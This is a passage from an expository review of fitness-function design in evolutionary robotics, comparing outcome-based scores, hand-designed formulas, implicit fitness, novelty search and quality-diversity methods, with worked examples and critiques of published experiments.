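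By the same reasoning, if two projects evolve similar abilities, the one that scores success alone has drawn more of its solution from the environment than the one that uses an elaborate formula. This is reasonable if the projects are otherwise alike, but they seldom are. Nelson and colleagues themselves point out that designers also add knowledge through their choice of sensors, training environments and starting conditions. The black stripe above the lamp switch is a small example. The fitness function did not reward looking at it, but the robots did much worse with their cameras disabled.

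Two peg-collecting projects show how a designer's knowledge of a task can go into the training sequence instead of the fitness function. Nolfi (1997) evolved robots with grippers to carry pegs out of an arena. He identified the sub-behaviours himself and used a scoring procedure so detailed that, according to the survey, only one overall solution could evolve, in which the robot wanders until it finds a peg, picks it up, goes to the edge and drops it. These robots succeeded in over 90 per cent of attempts. Nakamura (2000) studied almost the same task in simulation and scored robots only on how soon they finished. Each robot first trained with a peg already in its gripper, then with a peg directly in front of it, and only in the last stage had to search for one. The scoring didn't favour any method, but designing the training sequence required knowing that carrying, grasping and searching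 could be learned in that order.

The argument is more convincing when the body evolves too. Lipson and Pollack (2000) evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated machines together, scored them only on distance travelled, and then built some of the resulting machines. A designer can't specify the right gait for a body that doesn't exist yet, but can measure how far any body travels.

There is also some evidence that evolution can beat human designs when only the result is scored. Chernova and Veloso (2004) scored four-legged Sony AIBO robots on average speed and evolved gaits 20 per cent faster than the best hand-tuned ones, though evolution set only twelve numbers within a gait structure that people had supplied. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe an evolved swarm of small aircraft that learned to locate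 rescuers and spread out into a radio network using only signal strength, whereas existing engineering solutions needed absolute positions. That result compares evolution with conventional engineering, however, so it is weak evidence about which kind of fitness function works better.

Nelson and colleagues found that researchers had evolved a working controller for each of the field's common tasks using either an outcome score or a formula that contained little prior knowledge. They conclude that many of the arguments for elaborate formulas are unsound, at least for simple tasks. They also warn that most failed attempts probably go unpublished. A survey of published work therefore can't show how often each approach succeeds. Even if nine in ten attempts with outcome scores failed, compared with three in ten with hand-designed ones, a survey could still find published successes for both.

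The successes also cover a narrow range of tasks. The survey lists ten projects that scored only success, of which nine involved getting a robot to move and one involved pushing a ball. In one published partial failure, Augustsson and colleagues (2002) scored a winged robot on its height, and it learned to produce lift by flapping, but never enough to carry its own weight.

### Using the real body and surroundings

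Engineers usually design a robot's body, sensors and controller separately. *Evolutionary robotics* argues that this wastes opportunities, because a change in one can make the others much simpler. One robotic hand has 20 independent joints and is hard to control. Another gripper is an elastic bag of grains that moulds itself around an object and stiffens when a vacuum pump removes the air. A fitness function that counted objects lifted would apply to both, but one that rewarded correct finger positions would make no sense for the bag.

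Floreano and Urzelai give two examples of evolved robots that took such shortcuts. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved a robot that told shapes apart by comparing two well-placed light receptors, without elaborate image processing. Lund and Miglino (1998) evolved one that found a hidden location about as well as rats do. It had no map and used simple sequences of movements suited to the geometry of its surroundings.

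These shortcuts can also arise without an outcome score. Nelson and colleagues place Harvey's project among those whose formula changes in stages as the robots improve. The Khepera in the looped corridor also settled on a speed that suited its sensors, although Floreano and Mondada scored it on a hand-designed function. The most important condition is that the whole robot operates during the test. A hand-designed term hinders a shortcut only if it penalises it, and the designer often can't know beforehand whether it will.

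Floreano and Urzelai point out that the same opportunism can make a controller fragile, because one that relies on some regularity in its surroundings may fail when the lighting changes or somebody moves the furniture. The looping robots, for example, depended on the layout of their arena. Other researchers have tried to prevent such failures by adding noise or testing each robot in several environments, but Floreano and Urzelai object that both methods require the designer to know in advance what is likely to change.

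In simulation, evolution exploits the simulator's errors along with the rest of the environment. Macinnes and Di Paolo (2004) evolved simulated Lego robots for distance travelled, then built the best one. It covered about 14 centimetres a minute, roughly half the distance its simulated version covered in the same number of control steps.

### When a wheel wears out

Wear can make a hand-designed score rank robots wrongly. The navigation function, for example, penalises any difference Δv between the wheel speeds. Suppose one wheel wears down and has to turn slightly faster than the other for the robot to go straight, which makes Δv 0.04. A robot that makes this correction loses a fifth of its score, while one that turns both wheels equally keeps the full straightness factor but drifts in an arc. The drifting robot would still lose score if it came near a wall, but in the open it would score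 higher than the robot that corrects. If the score measured progress along the corridor instead, the robot that corrects would score higher.

This advantage exists only if robots are still being evaluated after the wheel has worn. In most projects, the experimenters evolve controllers first, often in simulation, and then copy the best one to a robot. After that, neither kind of fitness function affects what the robot does. The robot may still cope if its controller adapts during use, as the lamp robots' controllers did, but that adaptation comes from rules it inherited.

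The argument applies better to *embodied evolution*, in which a group of robots exchange and vary their controllers while they work, with no central computer choosing the parents. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) includes in its definition that the process continues after deployment. A controller that compensates for worn wheels can then score better and spread. But it may also spread to robots with sound wheels, where the correction would do harm. Selection of this kind seems more likely to help with faults that many robots share, or to favour controllers that adjust to whatever body they run on.

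Measurement is also harder in this setting, because each robot has to compute its own score. According to Bredeche and colleagues, typical measures include the number of resources collected, targets reached and collisions. Distance travelled is a poor choice, because a robot that estimates it by counting wheel turns will include the worn wheel's error, and Floreano and Urzelai consider such estimates unreliable even on an undamaged robot. Comparisons between controllers are also noisy, since each new controller starts wherever the last one left the robot, which may be a tight corner.

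*Evolutionary robotics* describes another approach, by Bongard and colleagues (2006). After a fault, their robot revises a model of its own body and uses it to adapt its controller, without needing a prepared list of possible faults. This approach also requires new evaluation after the damage.

Floreano and Urzelai concede that a robot scored on results might crawl instead of walking. That is harmless if the designer expected a legged robot to walk but didn't need it to. If the robot has to carry something level or protect its underside, distance is only part of the desired outcome, and the formula needs another term. Boeing and colleagues (2004) wanted a smooth gait from a two-legged robot, so they scored distance but subtracted a penalty for downward movement of the torso. A designer who cares how the robot moves will usually end up with a mixed score like this.

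### Selection without a written score

Implicit fitness takes the argument for scoring outcomes to its limit by removing the score. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021) note in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* that natural selection has no explicit criterion. Organisms struggle to survive and reproduce by whatever means they have, but most genetic algorithms replace this struggle with a written fitness function.

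Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, explain the difference as a reversal. Ordinarily, the algorithm measures fitness and uses it to decide who has offspring. Without a score, offspring come first, and an observer can only count them afterwards to see who was fit. (Confusingly, the same article uses "implicit fitness function" for a score based on results.)

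In many artificial-life systems, an organism's energy determines when it can reproduce. Suppose that each step uses 1 unit of energy, each piece of food supplies 10, and an organism born with 50 units reproduces when it reaches 100. An organism that finds food every five steps can reproduce after 50 steps, one that finds it every eight steps needs 200, and one that finds it every twelve steps will starve. The first will leave the most descendants, even though nobody ranks the three.

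Other systems rely on replication alone. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray developed around 1990, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. Lineages that copy themselves more successfully come to occupy more of the computer's memory.

Haasdijk and colleagues worked with a version for robots. Each robot continually broadcasts its genome over a short range. When its fixed lifetime ends, it stops and listens for a while, then randomly picks one of the genomes it has received, mutates it and starts again under the new controller. Genomes that keep their robots moving reach more listening robots, so they spread.

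The experiment used 100 simulated robots in an arena scattered with 300 red and green pucks. It ran for a million time steps and was repeated 64 times. With no score, the robots became better at spreading their genomes, eventually delivering them to listening robots about 40 times per thousand steps. They collected pucks only by accident as they drove about. In other runs, the listening robots favoured genomes whose carriers had collected more pucks. Those populations collected far more pucks and still spread their genomes at about the same rate.

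Removing the score removes the formula, its weights and the designer's choice of what counts as success. Strictly speaking, it also removes specification gaming, because an organism that reproduces by an unexpected trick has not cheated if nobody specified what it should do instead.

The designer still sets the conditions, and these influence what evolves. In the energy example, the designer chose the values 1, 10 and 100. When Haasdijk and colleagues cut the broadcasting range to about a third of a robot's length, selection built up more slowly and remained much weaker. Bredeche and colleagues cite work by Steyven and colleagues in which changing the supply and value of energy produced a range of behaviours.

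Nelson and colleagues call many artificial-life measures of survival "essentially objective functions", because somebody has decided that collecting food or energy icons keeps an organism alive. They would prefer a robot to fail when it physically stops working. They calculate that a population of 50 robots losing half its members in each of 100 generations would destroy 2,500 robots, so for now this approach is possible only in simulation.

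Implicit fitness suits the study of evolution itself. A biologist who wants to know how cooperation arises learns little from a population selected by a score for cooperating. *Evolutionary robotics* quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith as saying that researchers had been able to study only one evolving system and would have to build artificial ones to find general rules. Implicit fitness also leaves evolution free to produce behaviour other than the task the designer has in mind, which is a drawback for someone who wants robots to collect pucks.

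Haasdijk and colleagues wanted both, so they let the environment determine which genomes spread and used the number of pucks collected to choose among those that arrived. This simple outcome score proved incomplete when they changed the environment to slow down robots that collected a mixture of colours, so that a robot with equal numbers of red and green pucks moved at half speed. When the score was the total number of pucks, most populations ended up collecting almost entirely one colour. To get robots to collect both colours, the experimenters had to give more credit for whichever colour was scarcer among the robots' collections.

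## When an outcome score gives evolution too little guidance

Haasdijk and colleagues could select robots by the number of pucks they collected because a robot driving at random occasionally runs over one. In many other tasks, such as getting through a long maze, winning a team game or crossing a room on two legs, a robot almost never succeeds by luck. If the score counts only the finished result, all failures score the same. Partial credit for near misses can separate them, but it can also lead the population towards behaviour that only resembles success.

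### When every robot scores zero

Suppose a random controller completes a task once in 10,000 trials, and each of the 100 robots in the first generation gets one trial. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1 per cent. If they all fail, every robot scores zero and the algorithm has no basis for choosing parents, which is known as the bootstrap problem. Mutation still changes the controllers, but without guidance from selection. If each generation amounts to another 100 random draws, the first success takes about 100 generations on average.

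Adding trials raises the chance of a success only slowly. Giving each robot 50 trials raises the chance in the first generation to 39 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 30,000 trials in total. At 24 seconds each, the length Floreano and Mondada used in their corridor, those 30,000 trials would take one real robot more than eight days.

Even the first success may not lead to further progress. If one controller in 10,000 can do the task reliably, it will probably succeed again, and so will some of its offspring. But if every controller has the same tiny chance of success, the winner was just lucky and its offspring inherit nothing useful. Selection can also miss real improvements. A controller that succeeds once in 1,000 trials is ten times better than rivals that succeed once in 10,000, but if it is tested only once, it still has a 99.9% chance of scoring zero.

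### When a higher score leads away from the goal

Designers often respond by scoring how close each robot came to the goal. Suppose a maze's goal is 10 metres from the start in a straight line, and a robot's score is 20 minus its final distance from the goal in metres. A robot that never moves scores 10. One corridor heads straight for the goal but ends at a wall 2 metres short, so a robot that drives to the end scores 18. The only corridor that reaches the goal first leads away from it. A robot that gets only as far as the first bend in that corridor finishes 14 metres from the goal and scores 6.

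The robot that has made progress scores less than the one that has done nothing, so the population collects in the dead end. Reaching the goal would score 20, but a lineage would first have to pass through much lower scores, and selection removes it before it gets there. Researchers call such a score deceptive. A success-or-failure score would not be deceptive in this maze, but it would give all three robots zero.

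Deception can also arise without partial credit. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a two-legged robot scored on distance travelled. The robot can raise its score by falling further forward, like the toppling creatures. Swinging its legs back and forth is a step towards walking, but a robot that starts to do this usually falls over anyway, so selection gives it no credit. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a woven finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them and you have to start by pushing them together.

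Many evolutionary algorithms try to avoid such traps by keeping the population varied, for instance by making similar controllers share their fitness. Lehman and Stanley object that these methods still rely on the misleading score. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the problem is worse for more ambitious objectives, because their scores give less guidance about which direction to take.

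### Building up to the task in stages

The remedies differ in how much they require of the designer. *Beyond black-box optimization* separates task-specific aids, which require knowledge of how to solve the task, from task-agnostic ones, which do not. Incremental evolution, which starts the population on an easier problem, is usually near the task-specific end.

In one version, the designer changes the fitness function. They list the abilities the task requires in order and write a score for each. The population evolves on the first score until it reaches a chosen standard, then continues on the next. Harvey and colleagues (1994) evolved a vision-guided robot this way, using a big target, then a small one, then a moving one. The designer has to know which abilities matter, in what order robots can acquire them and when to move on. Lehman and Stanley doubt that anyone can work this out in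 advance for a very ambitious task.

Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen, in *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers*, extended the idea by evolving a separate controller for each part of the task. Their robot, an e-puck 75 millimetres across, had to leave a room with obstacles in it, find a teammate in a maze with two successive junctions, and lead the teammate back. Lights flashing on the left or right of the entrance corridor showed which way to turn at each junction.

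They first tried to evolve a single neural network for the maze. A robot that found the teammate scored 1 plus the fraction of its time left over. One that hit a wall or took a wrong branch scored at most a third, depending on how close it finished, and one that ran out of time scored zero. After ten runs of 1,000 generations each, the evolved controllers solved the maze in 40 per cent of tests on average, and the best solved it in 83 per cent.

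Duarte and colleagues then evolved three small networks, to follow a wall, turn left and turn right, each in its own practice corridors. They evolved a fourth network to choose which of the three to use. This fourth network was scored in the same way as the failed single network, yet the combined controllers solved the maze in 93 per cent of tests on average. The score was evidently good enough once evolution no longer had to discover steering and route-finding together. The new controllers also had a different structure, which may account for some of the gain.

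For the whole rescue, the designers rewarded the top-level network for following their plan. Its fitness depended on the share of time in which it activated the controller they had assigned to each part of the task, with no bonus for completing the rescue. The ten controllers evolved this way succeeded in 85 per cent of simulated tests on average. The best one also succeeded in 22 of 24 trials on a real e-puck, in which the experimenters triggered the sensor for the teammate by remote control.

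Designers can also keep the score fixed and change the environment. Gomez and Miikkulainen (1997) evolved controllers to catch a prey that stood still at first, then made it faster as the population improved. According to Duarte and colleagues, this helped evolution get started and produced more efficient and more general controllers than evolving them directly on the full task. The designer doesn't need to know how to catch a fast prey, only that a slow one is easier to catch and requires some of the same skills.

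That last assumption can fail. Christensen and Dorigo (2006) evolved controllers for a group of connected robots that had to move towards a light without falling into holes. They found that neither training on sub-tasks separately nor making the surroundings gradually harder did better than evolving on the whole task from the start. Duarte and colleagues describe the task as highly integrated. Perhaps a robot that has learned to head for the light has to relearn much of that behaviour once there are holes in the way.

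### A hand-designed score that drops out

A designer can also start evolution with a hand-designed score and then switch to scoring outcomes. Nelson, Grant and colleagues did this in *Evolution of Complex Autonomous Robot Behaviors using Competitive Fitness* for a robot version of capture the flag. Two teams of robots each protect a stationary goal in a maze, and the first team to get a robot within a set range of the opposing goal wins. The robots can hardly move sensibly at first, and in one run no first-generation controller won a game, even in the simplest maze.

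Each controller plays two games, and its score has two modes. If it wins neither game, it receives

F₁ = −α × (D − d) − s − m

Here d is the distance travelled by the best robot on its team, and D is half the longest dimension of the maze. The constant α sets the size of the penalty for travelling less than D. The terms s and m are fixed penalties, s for getting stuck and m for sending the motors commands outside their range. The score is never above zero.

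If the controller wins at least one game, the algorithm discards F₁ and awards points only for results: 3 for two wins, 1 for a win and a draw, and 0.5 for a win and a loss. A team that wins one game by accident therefore outranks a team that explores better but wins none. The better half of the population replaces the worse half in each generation, so once half of the controllers have won a game, distance no longer affects which controllers reproduce.

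The designers needed to know only that a team must move around the maze before it can win, which is far less than they would need to know to design a sequence of sub-tasks. Unlike a term in a weighted sum, the distance term drops out, so a poor choice of starting term matters mainly in the early generations. It could still delay the first wins or lead the population to a point where wins are hard to reach.

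### Competition

Nelson and colleagues' robots played against other members of their own population. In competitive selection, early opponents are weak and improve along with the population, so nobody has to design a series of harder tests. Two populations, such as pursuers and evaders, can also compete, with each side scored on its results against the other. Hillis (1990) applied the same idea to test cases, evolving them alongside the solutions they tested.

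With competition, the designer supplies little beyond the rules of the game. But if no agent can win yet, the bootstrap problem remains, so the capture-the-flag score needed a distance term.

Lehman and Stanley list several ways competition can stall. Players may settle into mediocre play that neither side gains by changing. They may cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one. Or one population may get so far ahead that every member of the other always loses. The losers then all have the same score, which is the bootstrap problem again.

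A competitive score also cannot show whether play is improving, because a tournament of 100 games produces at most 100 wins whether the players are novices or experts. Nelson and colleagues therefore tested their finished controllers against one they had programmed by hand.

They evolved four populations in simulation. The controllers were neural networks with at least 150 inputs from processed video and, according to Nelson, in *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics*, about 5,000 connection weights. The populations differed in two ways:

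| Population | Mazes | Opponents in each tournament | Against the hand-written controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardest only | One for everybody | Won a modest majority |
| 2 | Hardest only | Drawn at random for each game | Did not outperform it |
| 3 | Seven in sequence | One for everybody | Did not outperform it |
| 4 | Seven in sequence | Drawn at random for each game | Won a modest majority |

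The best controller from each population played 240 games from the same set of random starting positions. In the run Nelson and colleagues plot for the hardest maze, no controller won both of its games until after the 100th generation. In the staged run they plot, the best controllers were winning early, but the population needed 250 generations to get through the seven mazes.

Staging the mazes brought no clear advantage. Nelson and colleagues think this is because the distance term had already dealt with the bootstrap problem. That seems plausible, but all four populations had the distance term, so comparing them cannot test this explanation. There was also only one population for each combination, so luck could explain which two did best.

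### Evaluators that evolve with the players

When a population competes only against current opponents, it can also lose the ability to beat older ones. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping past champions as test opponents. The game is again capture the flag, but between teams of three simulated boats on a field of 160 by 80 metres. The evolving strategies are Python programs of 500 to 1,700 lines. A large language model replaces random mutation, rewriting each program after receiving its results against each opponent. The search starts from four handwritten strategies that can already play, which avoids the bootstrap problem.

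A program's fitness is a weighted average of its results against a pool of opponents. Li and colleagues change the evaluator in three ways as the search goes on. A new champion joins the pool, so later programs have to beat it too. The system also doubles the weight of the opponent that the champion beats least often. With five opponents weighted at 0.2 each, for example, the hardest would go up to 0.4 and the others would drop to 0.15. Finally, the most promising programs play 20 games against each opponent instead of 3.

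The extra games matter because short tests are noisy. If a program's true win rate against an opponent is 50%, the standard error of its measured win rate is about 29 percentage points after 3 games and 11 after 20. In the researchers' preliminary check, scores from 3 games were almost unrelated to scores from longer tests, with a rank correlation of 0.11.

Li and colleagues compared their system, FAMOU, with two others that keep the evaluator fixed, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Each ran three times for 400 iterations with each of two language models. The final programs played five opponents used during evolution and five they had never met. These are the average win rates with the better-performing model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

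| System | Familiar opponents | New opponents | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% | 68% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% | 56% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% | 50% |

ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against the familiar opponents and much worse against new ones. A designer who tested only against the familiar opponents would have picked the wrong system. One would expect this if a fixed evaluator rewards programs for exploiting particular opponents.

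The evidence that co-evolution caused the difference is weaker. Li and colleagues removed one mechanism at a time, using the other language model. Removing the longer tests lowered their combined measure of wins and scoring margin the most, from 0.521 to 0.385. Keeping past champions out of the pool lowered it to 0.450, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.084). They ran each variant only once. The main comparison also gave the systems equal numbers of iterations, but FAMOU used more computing time because of its extra games.

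The designers also put tactical advice in the instructions sent with every request to the language model. They recommend two attackers and one defender as a sound baseline, and suggest switching lanes to avoid defenders. The fitness function includes neither idea, but both can influence the programs from the first rewrite.

### Searching for novelty

Novelty search deals with deception more drastically, by removing the objective from selection. Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* as a way to reward agents for behaving differently from earlier ones. Such agents may be stepping stones to a solution even if they score badly on the task.

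The designer first chooses a way to describe each agent's behaviour as a list of numbers, or vector. For a robot in a maze, this could be the two coordinates of the place where it stopped. The algorithm then compares the new vector x with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier agents. It finds the k most similar ones, μ₁ to μₖ, and takes the average distance to them as the novelty score:

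ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) ÷ k

Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. One that stops at 8 metres is 5 and 6 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores the average, 5.5. The most novel agents reproduce, and any agent whose score exceeds a threshold enters the archive. Once several robots have stopped near 8 metres, another that stops there scores low, and the archive keeps the search from drifting back to places it has explored. The algorithm checks whether an agent has reached the goal only to determine when to end the search.

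In the 2011 experiments, Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two mazes with misleading dead ends. They evolved the controllers with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. In one set of runs, they scored each robot on its final distance from the goal. In another, they scored it on the novelty of its final position, with k set to 15, and in a third they assigned scores at random. All other settings were the same, and each run had up to 250,000 evaluations to get a robot to the goal.

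| Maze | Scored on distance to goal | Scored on novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search took an average of 18,274 evaluations to solve the medium maze, while selecting for nearness to the goal took 56,334. In the hard maze, selecting for nearness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search solved it nearly every time, after an average of 35,109 evaluations.

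In all three conditions, the robots had sensors that indicated the direction of the goal. Novelty search removed the goal only from the selection rule, so the result doesn't show that the robots could have found their way without any information about the goal.

Lehman and Stanley also tried the two-legged walker, and found that controllers evolved for distance travelled less far than those evolved for novelty. Over 50 runs, the distance controllers averaged 2.88 metres in 15 seconds and the novelty controllers 4.04 metres. The best distance walker covered 6.8 metres, and the best novelty walker 13.7 metres. More than 40 per cent of the distance runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

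### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not reward refining a solution. If the description of behaviour contains only a robot's final position, a robot that reaches the goal slowly looks identical to one that reaches it quickly. Mouret (2009) repeated the maze experiment with a different algorithm and found that novelty alone reached a solution fastest, but that treating novelty and nearness to the goal as two separate objectives gave more precise solutions.

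Quality diversity methods search for many different kinds of behaviour and a good example of each. Novelty search with local competition gives every agent two objectives, its novelty and its performance relative to the agents that behave most like it, measured for example by how many of them it beats. A slow crawler is therefore compared with other crawlers rather than with the fastest runner in the population.

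MAP-Elites, which *Evolutionary robotics* lists among the most widely adopted of these algorithms, replaces the neighbours with a fixed grid. The designer picks a few features of behaviour and divides each into intervals, and each combination of intervals forms a cell. The algorithm tests an agent, finds its cell and measures its quality. If the cell is empty or holds a worse agent, the new agent takes it. The algorithm then picks an agent from the grid, mutates it, tests the result, and repeats this many thousands of times.

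Suppose MAP-Elites sorts a four-legged robot's gaits into a grid by how much each leg is used, and scores each gait by how far the robot walks. The best gait overall may cover 5 metres, while the best one that barely uses the left front leg covers 2. Selecting on distance alone would discard the second gait, but MAP-Elites keeps it because it is the best in its cell.

A gait that rarely uses the left front leg becomes valuable if that leg breaks. Cully and colleagues (2015) built a map of good gaits in simulation and gave it to a real robot. When the robot's performance dropped, for instance after damage, it tried promising gaits from the map until one worked well enough. Researchers have also tried using quality diversity to counter reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the signal that scores it.

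The quality measure is still a fitness function, so it can be wrong, but its influence is more limited because a high scorer can displace only agents that behave similarly. In the deceptive maze, with cells based on final position, the robots in the dead end could not displace the one that had reached the first bend.

### Choosing what counts as different

The main objection to these methods is that the designer must still specify how to describe behaviour. Lehman and Stanley conceded this in their first paper on the subject, writing that the novelty measure, "like the fitness function", must suit the task. They did not claim that it would be easier to set up than a fitness function. Final position suits a maze because the task is to reach a position. The designer has to know that location matters, but not which way the robot should go.

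A poor description of behaviour can reintroduce deception. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot in the hard maze only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Under that description, a robot in a dead end looks the same as one on the correct route at the same distance from the goal, so once the search has found the first, the second no longer seems new.

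Describing behaviour less precisely did little harm as long as the description still separated distant places. Lehman and Stanley laid grids over the maze and treated all positions in a square as identical. Even with only 16 squares, the worst case, the search reached the goal after an average of 117,107 evaluations. Recording the robot's position 200 times during its trial, a vector of 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search either. They attribute the lack of slowdown partly to NEAT, which starts with simple networks and so tends to produce orderly behaviour before erratic wandering.

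A large behaviour space was a problem for novelty search only when robots could fill it without acquiring any skill that the task required. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into unlimited empty space. A robot could then earn a high novelty score by leaving in a slightly new direction, without learning to navigate the corridors. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs and the distance score in 2 of 100, a difference that was not statistically significant.

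Lehman and Stanley suggest allowing only agents that meet some minimal criterion to reproduce. For example, a designer could let only robots that finish inside the maze reproduce. This would keep the search out of the empty space beyond the walls, but it would also rule out any route that passes through the gap in the walls and ends outside, so the designer has to be sure that no useful stepping stone lies there.

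## Experiments that compare fitness functions

Most projects use a single fitness function, so their results don't show how the same robot would have performed under another one. A fair comparison keeps the task, the robot and the evolutionary algorithm the same and changes only the score. Lehman and Stanley made this kind of comparison for novelty, but few researchers have compared outcome scores with hand-designed ones in this way.

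### Three scores in three labyrinths

Wales and colleagues published the most direct comparison in 2000. They wanted a simulated Khepera to drive all the way round a labyrinth, a winding passage with no choice of route. Their sensory-state score rewarded centred, fast and straight driving, their behavioural-expression score rewarded only fast and straight driving, and their task-achievement score counted only the floor covered.

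They also built three labyrinths, because they suspected that the best score would depend on where the robots trained. The plain one had only right-angled turns and passages of equal width. Another added a dead end, where the robot had to turn around completely, and some corners that its sensors could hardly detect. The hardest had bends of many different angles and passages of uneven width.

Wales and colleagues ran evolution four times for each of the nine combinations of score and labyrinth, with 30 robots and 300 generations per run. The controller was a neural network with eight inputs from the infra-red sensors, three hidden neurons and four outputs. Evolution set only the network's connection strengths. Each trial lasted 300 simulated seconds, enough for two laps.

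They kept the best network from each of the 36 runs and tested it four times in every labyrinth. A test counted as a success only if the robot travelled the entire path.

The sensory-state score did poorly despite being the most elaborate. Evolution repeatedly produced simple, useless behaviours that scored well, and the experimenters patched the formula each time until they themselves considered it ad hoc and unwieldy. They don't list the loopholes, but one might be that a robot squarely facing a wall can get equal readings on both sides without being centred in the passage.

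Even with the patches, few of these robots completed a labyrinth. The networks trained in the plain labyrinth did equally well in all three labyrinths, but this is weak evidence of robust behaviour because one of the four networks produced all the successes. The other three never completed a test.

The behavioural-expression score produced the best robots, but only when they trained in the labyrinth with varied angles. Those robots did well in all three labyrinths and coped with the dead end, which they had never encountered before. Robots evolved with the same score in the other two labyrinths often turned around at a bend and drove back. Some of those trained in the plain labyrinth drove back and forth along one straight stretch.

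Wales and colleagues think the angles of the turns explain this. A robot can swing blindly through a fixed angle towards the nearest clear heading if every turn is 90 or 180 degrees, but if the angles vary, it has to keep reading its sensors as it turns, a skill that also works in a dead end. If they are right, the training labyrinth affected the results as much as the fitness function did.

The task-achievement score was by far the simplest. Robots evolved with it consistently completed the plain labyrinth, but in the other two labyrinths they did little better than the sensory-state robots. They also got stuck on corners and in angles, which never happened to robots evolved with the other two scores. Robots earned nothing for going back over floor already counted as visited, so evolution favoured those that tended not to turn, and some of these couldn't turn far enough to get out of a corner.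 The task-achievement score also lacked the collision penalty included in the other two, which may have contributed.

### Why the robots wove from side to side

Many of the task-achievement robots snaked along the passages instead of driving straight, because of how the program measured the floor. It divided the labyrinth into square cells 30 units wide, while the robot was a disc 60 units across. At each moment the program marked only the cell at the robot's current position, presumably the position of its centre, so the robot got credit for one cell even when its body lay over several.

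Suppose a passage is 120 units wide and 600 units long. The robot's centre must stay at least 30 units from each wall, so it can reach a strip 60 units wide, which holds two columns of 20 cells. A robot that drives straight down one column visits 20 cells. A robot that weaves along the line between the columns, crossing it once every 30 units, visits all 40 on an only slightly longer path. Each trial lasted long enough for two laps, and a second straight lap along the same line would reach no new cells, so the robots had time to weave.

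Other robots clung to the walls, which slowed them down so much that they ran out of time in the final test.

Elsewhere in the paper, Wales and colleagues describe the cells as robot-sized, so they may not have intended such a fine grid. If the cells had been as wide as the passage, robots would have had no incentive to weave, because they could have reached new cells only by going forward. The fault was in the measuring code, and a different outcome score might have avoided it.

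The task-achievement score measured how much floor the robot touched, which is slightly different from getting all the way round, the outcome checked in the final test. This limits what we can conclude from the comparison. Nobody tried a score for progress along the path. The equal training time may also have held the task-achievement robots back. Wales and colleagues say they saw hints of more robust robots in further trials that used the same score with a larger population, much longer training and a more complex labyrinth.

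Four runs per combination is also very few. Suppose we count each run as a success or a failure and compare two scores with Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. Four successes against none would be significant at the 5 per cent level, but four against one would not. Testing each network several times hardly helps, because the tests of one network are not independent evidence about the score. Trianni and López-Ibáñez used twenty runs per score in their maze and beacon experiments, and with that many, 16 successes against 8 would be significant.

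### A near-tie on a real robot

In 2006, Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis compared three fitness functions on a physical robot in *An Empirical Study for Fitness Function Selection in Fuzzy Logic Controllers*. The robot had to drive past obstacles to a target in an arena of 3.7 by 4.5 metres. Its fuzzy logic controller followed if–then rules that used loosely defined terms such as "close" and "fast". A person wrote the rules, and evolution adjusted only the definitions of the terms, such as how near an obstacle has to be to count as close.

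The outcome score measured how much nearer to the target the robot finished. The hand-designed score ignored the target and rewarded speed and clearance:

f = average wheel speed × (*a*F + *a*L + *a*R)

The three *a* terms are readings from the front, left and right distance sensors as fractions of their maximum range, so each is 1 when the sensor detects nothing. The mixed score added these three readings to the measure of distance. All three scores also penalised robots whose average sensor reading fell below 0.3, which eliminated those stuck against an obstacle. Even the outcome score therefore contained a small hand-designed element.

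For each score, the experimenters evolved controllers for 80 generations, with 30 seconds per trial, and gave the best controller one minute on each of four routes. They calculated an efficiency figure from four measurements: how close the robot got to the target, how long that took, its average sensor reading and its average speed. On each measurement, the best of the three robots got 1 and the others got proportionally less, so the maximum total was 4.

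| Fitness function | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to target | 3.732 | 3.715 | 3.837 | 3.859 | 3.786 |
| Speed and clearance | 3.567 | 3.583 | 3.816 | 3.981 | 3.737 |
| Distance and clearance | 4.000 | 3.700 | 3.681 | 3.778 | 3.790 |

Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis conclude that the mixed score suits the task best. Its lead over the outcome score is 0.004 out of 4, and each score ranked first on at least one route. They appear to have run evolution only once for each score, so a second run could easily have changed the ranking.

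The ranking also depends on which measures go into the efficiency figure. Sensor readings and speed are terms of the hand-designed score, while distance is the outcome score. When the experimenters left distance out of the figure, the hand-designed score moved from last place to first, with 2.918 against 2.878 for the outcome score and 2.836 for the mixed one.

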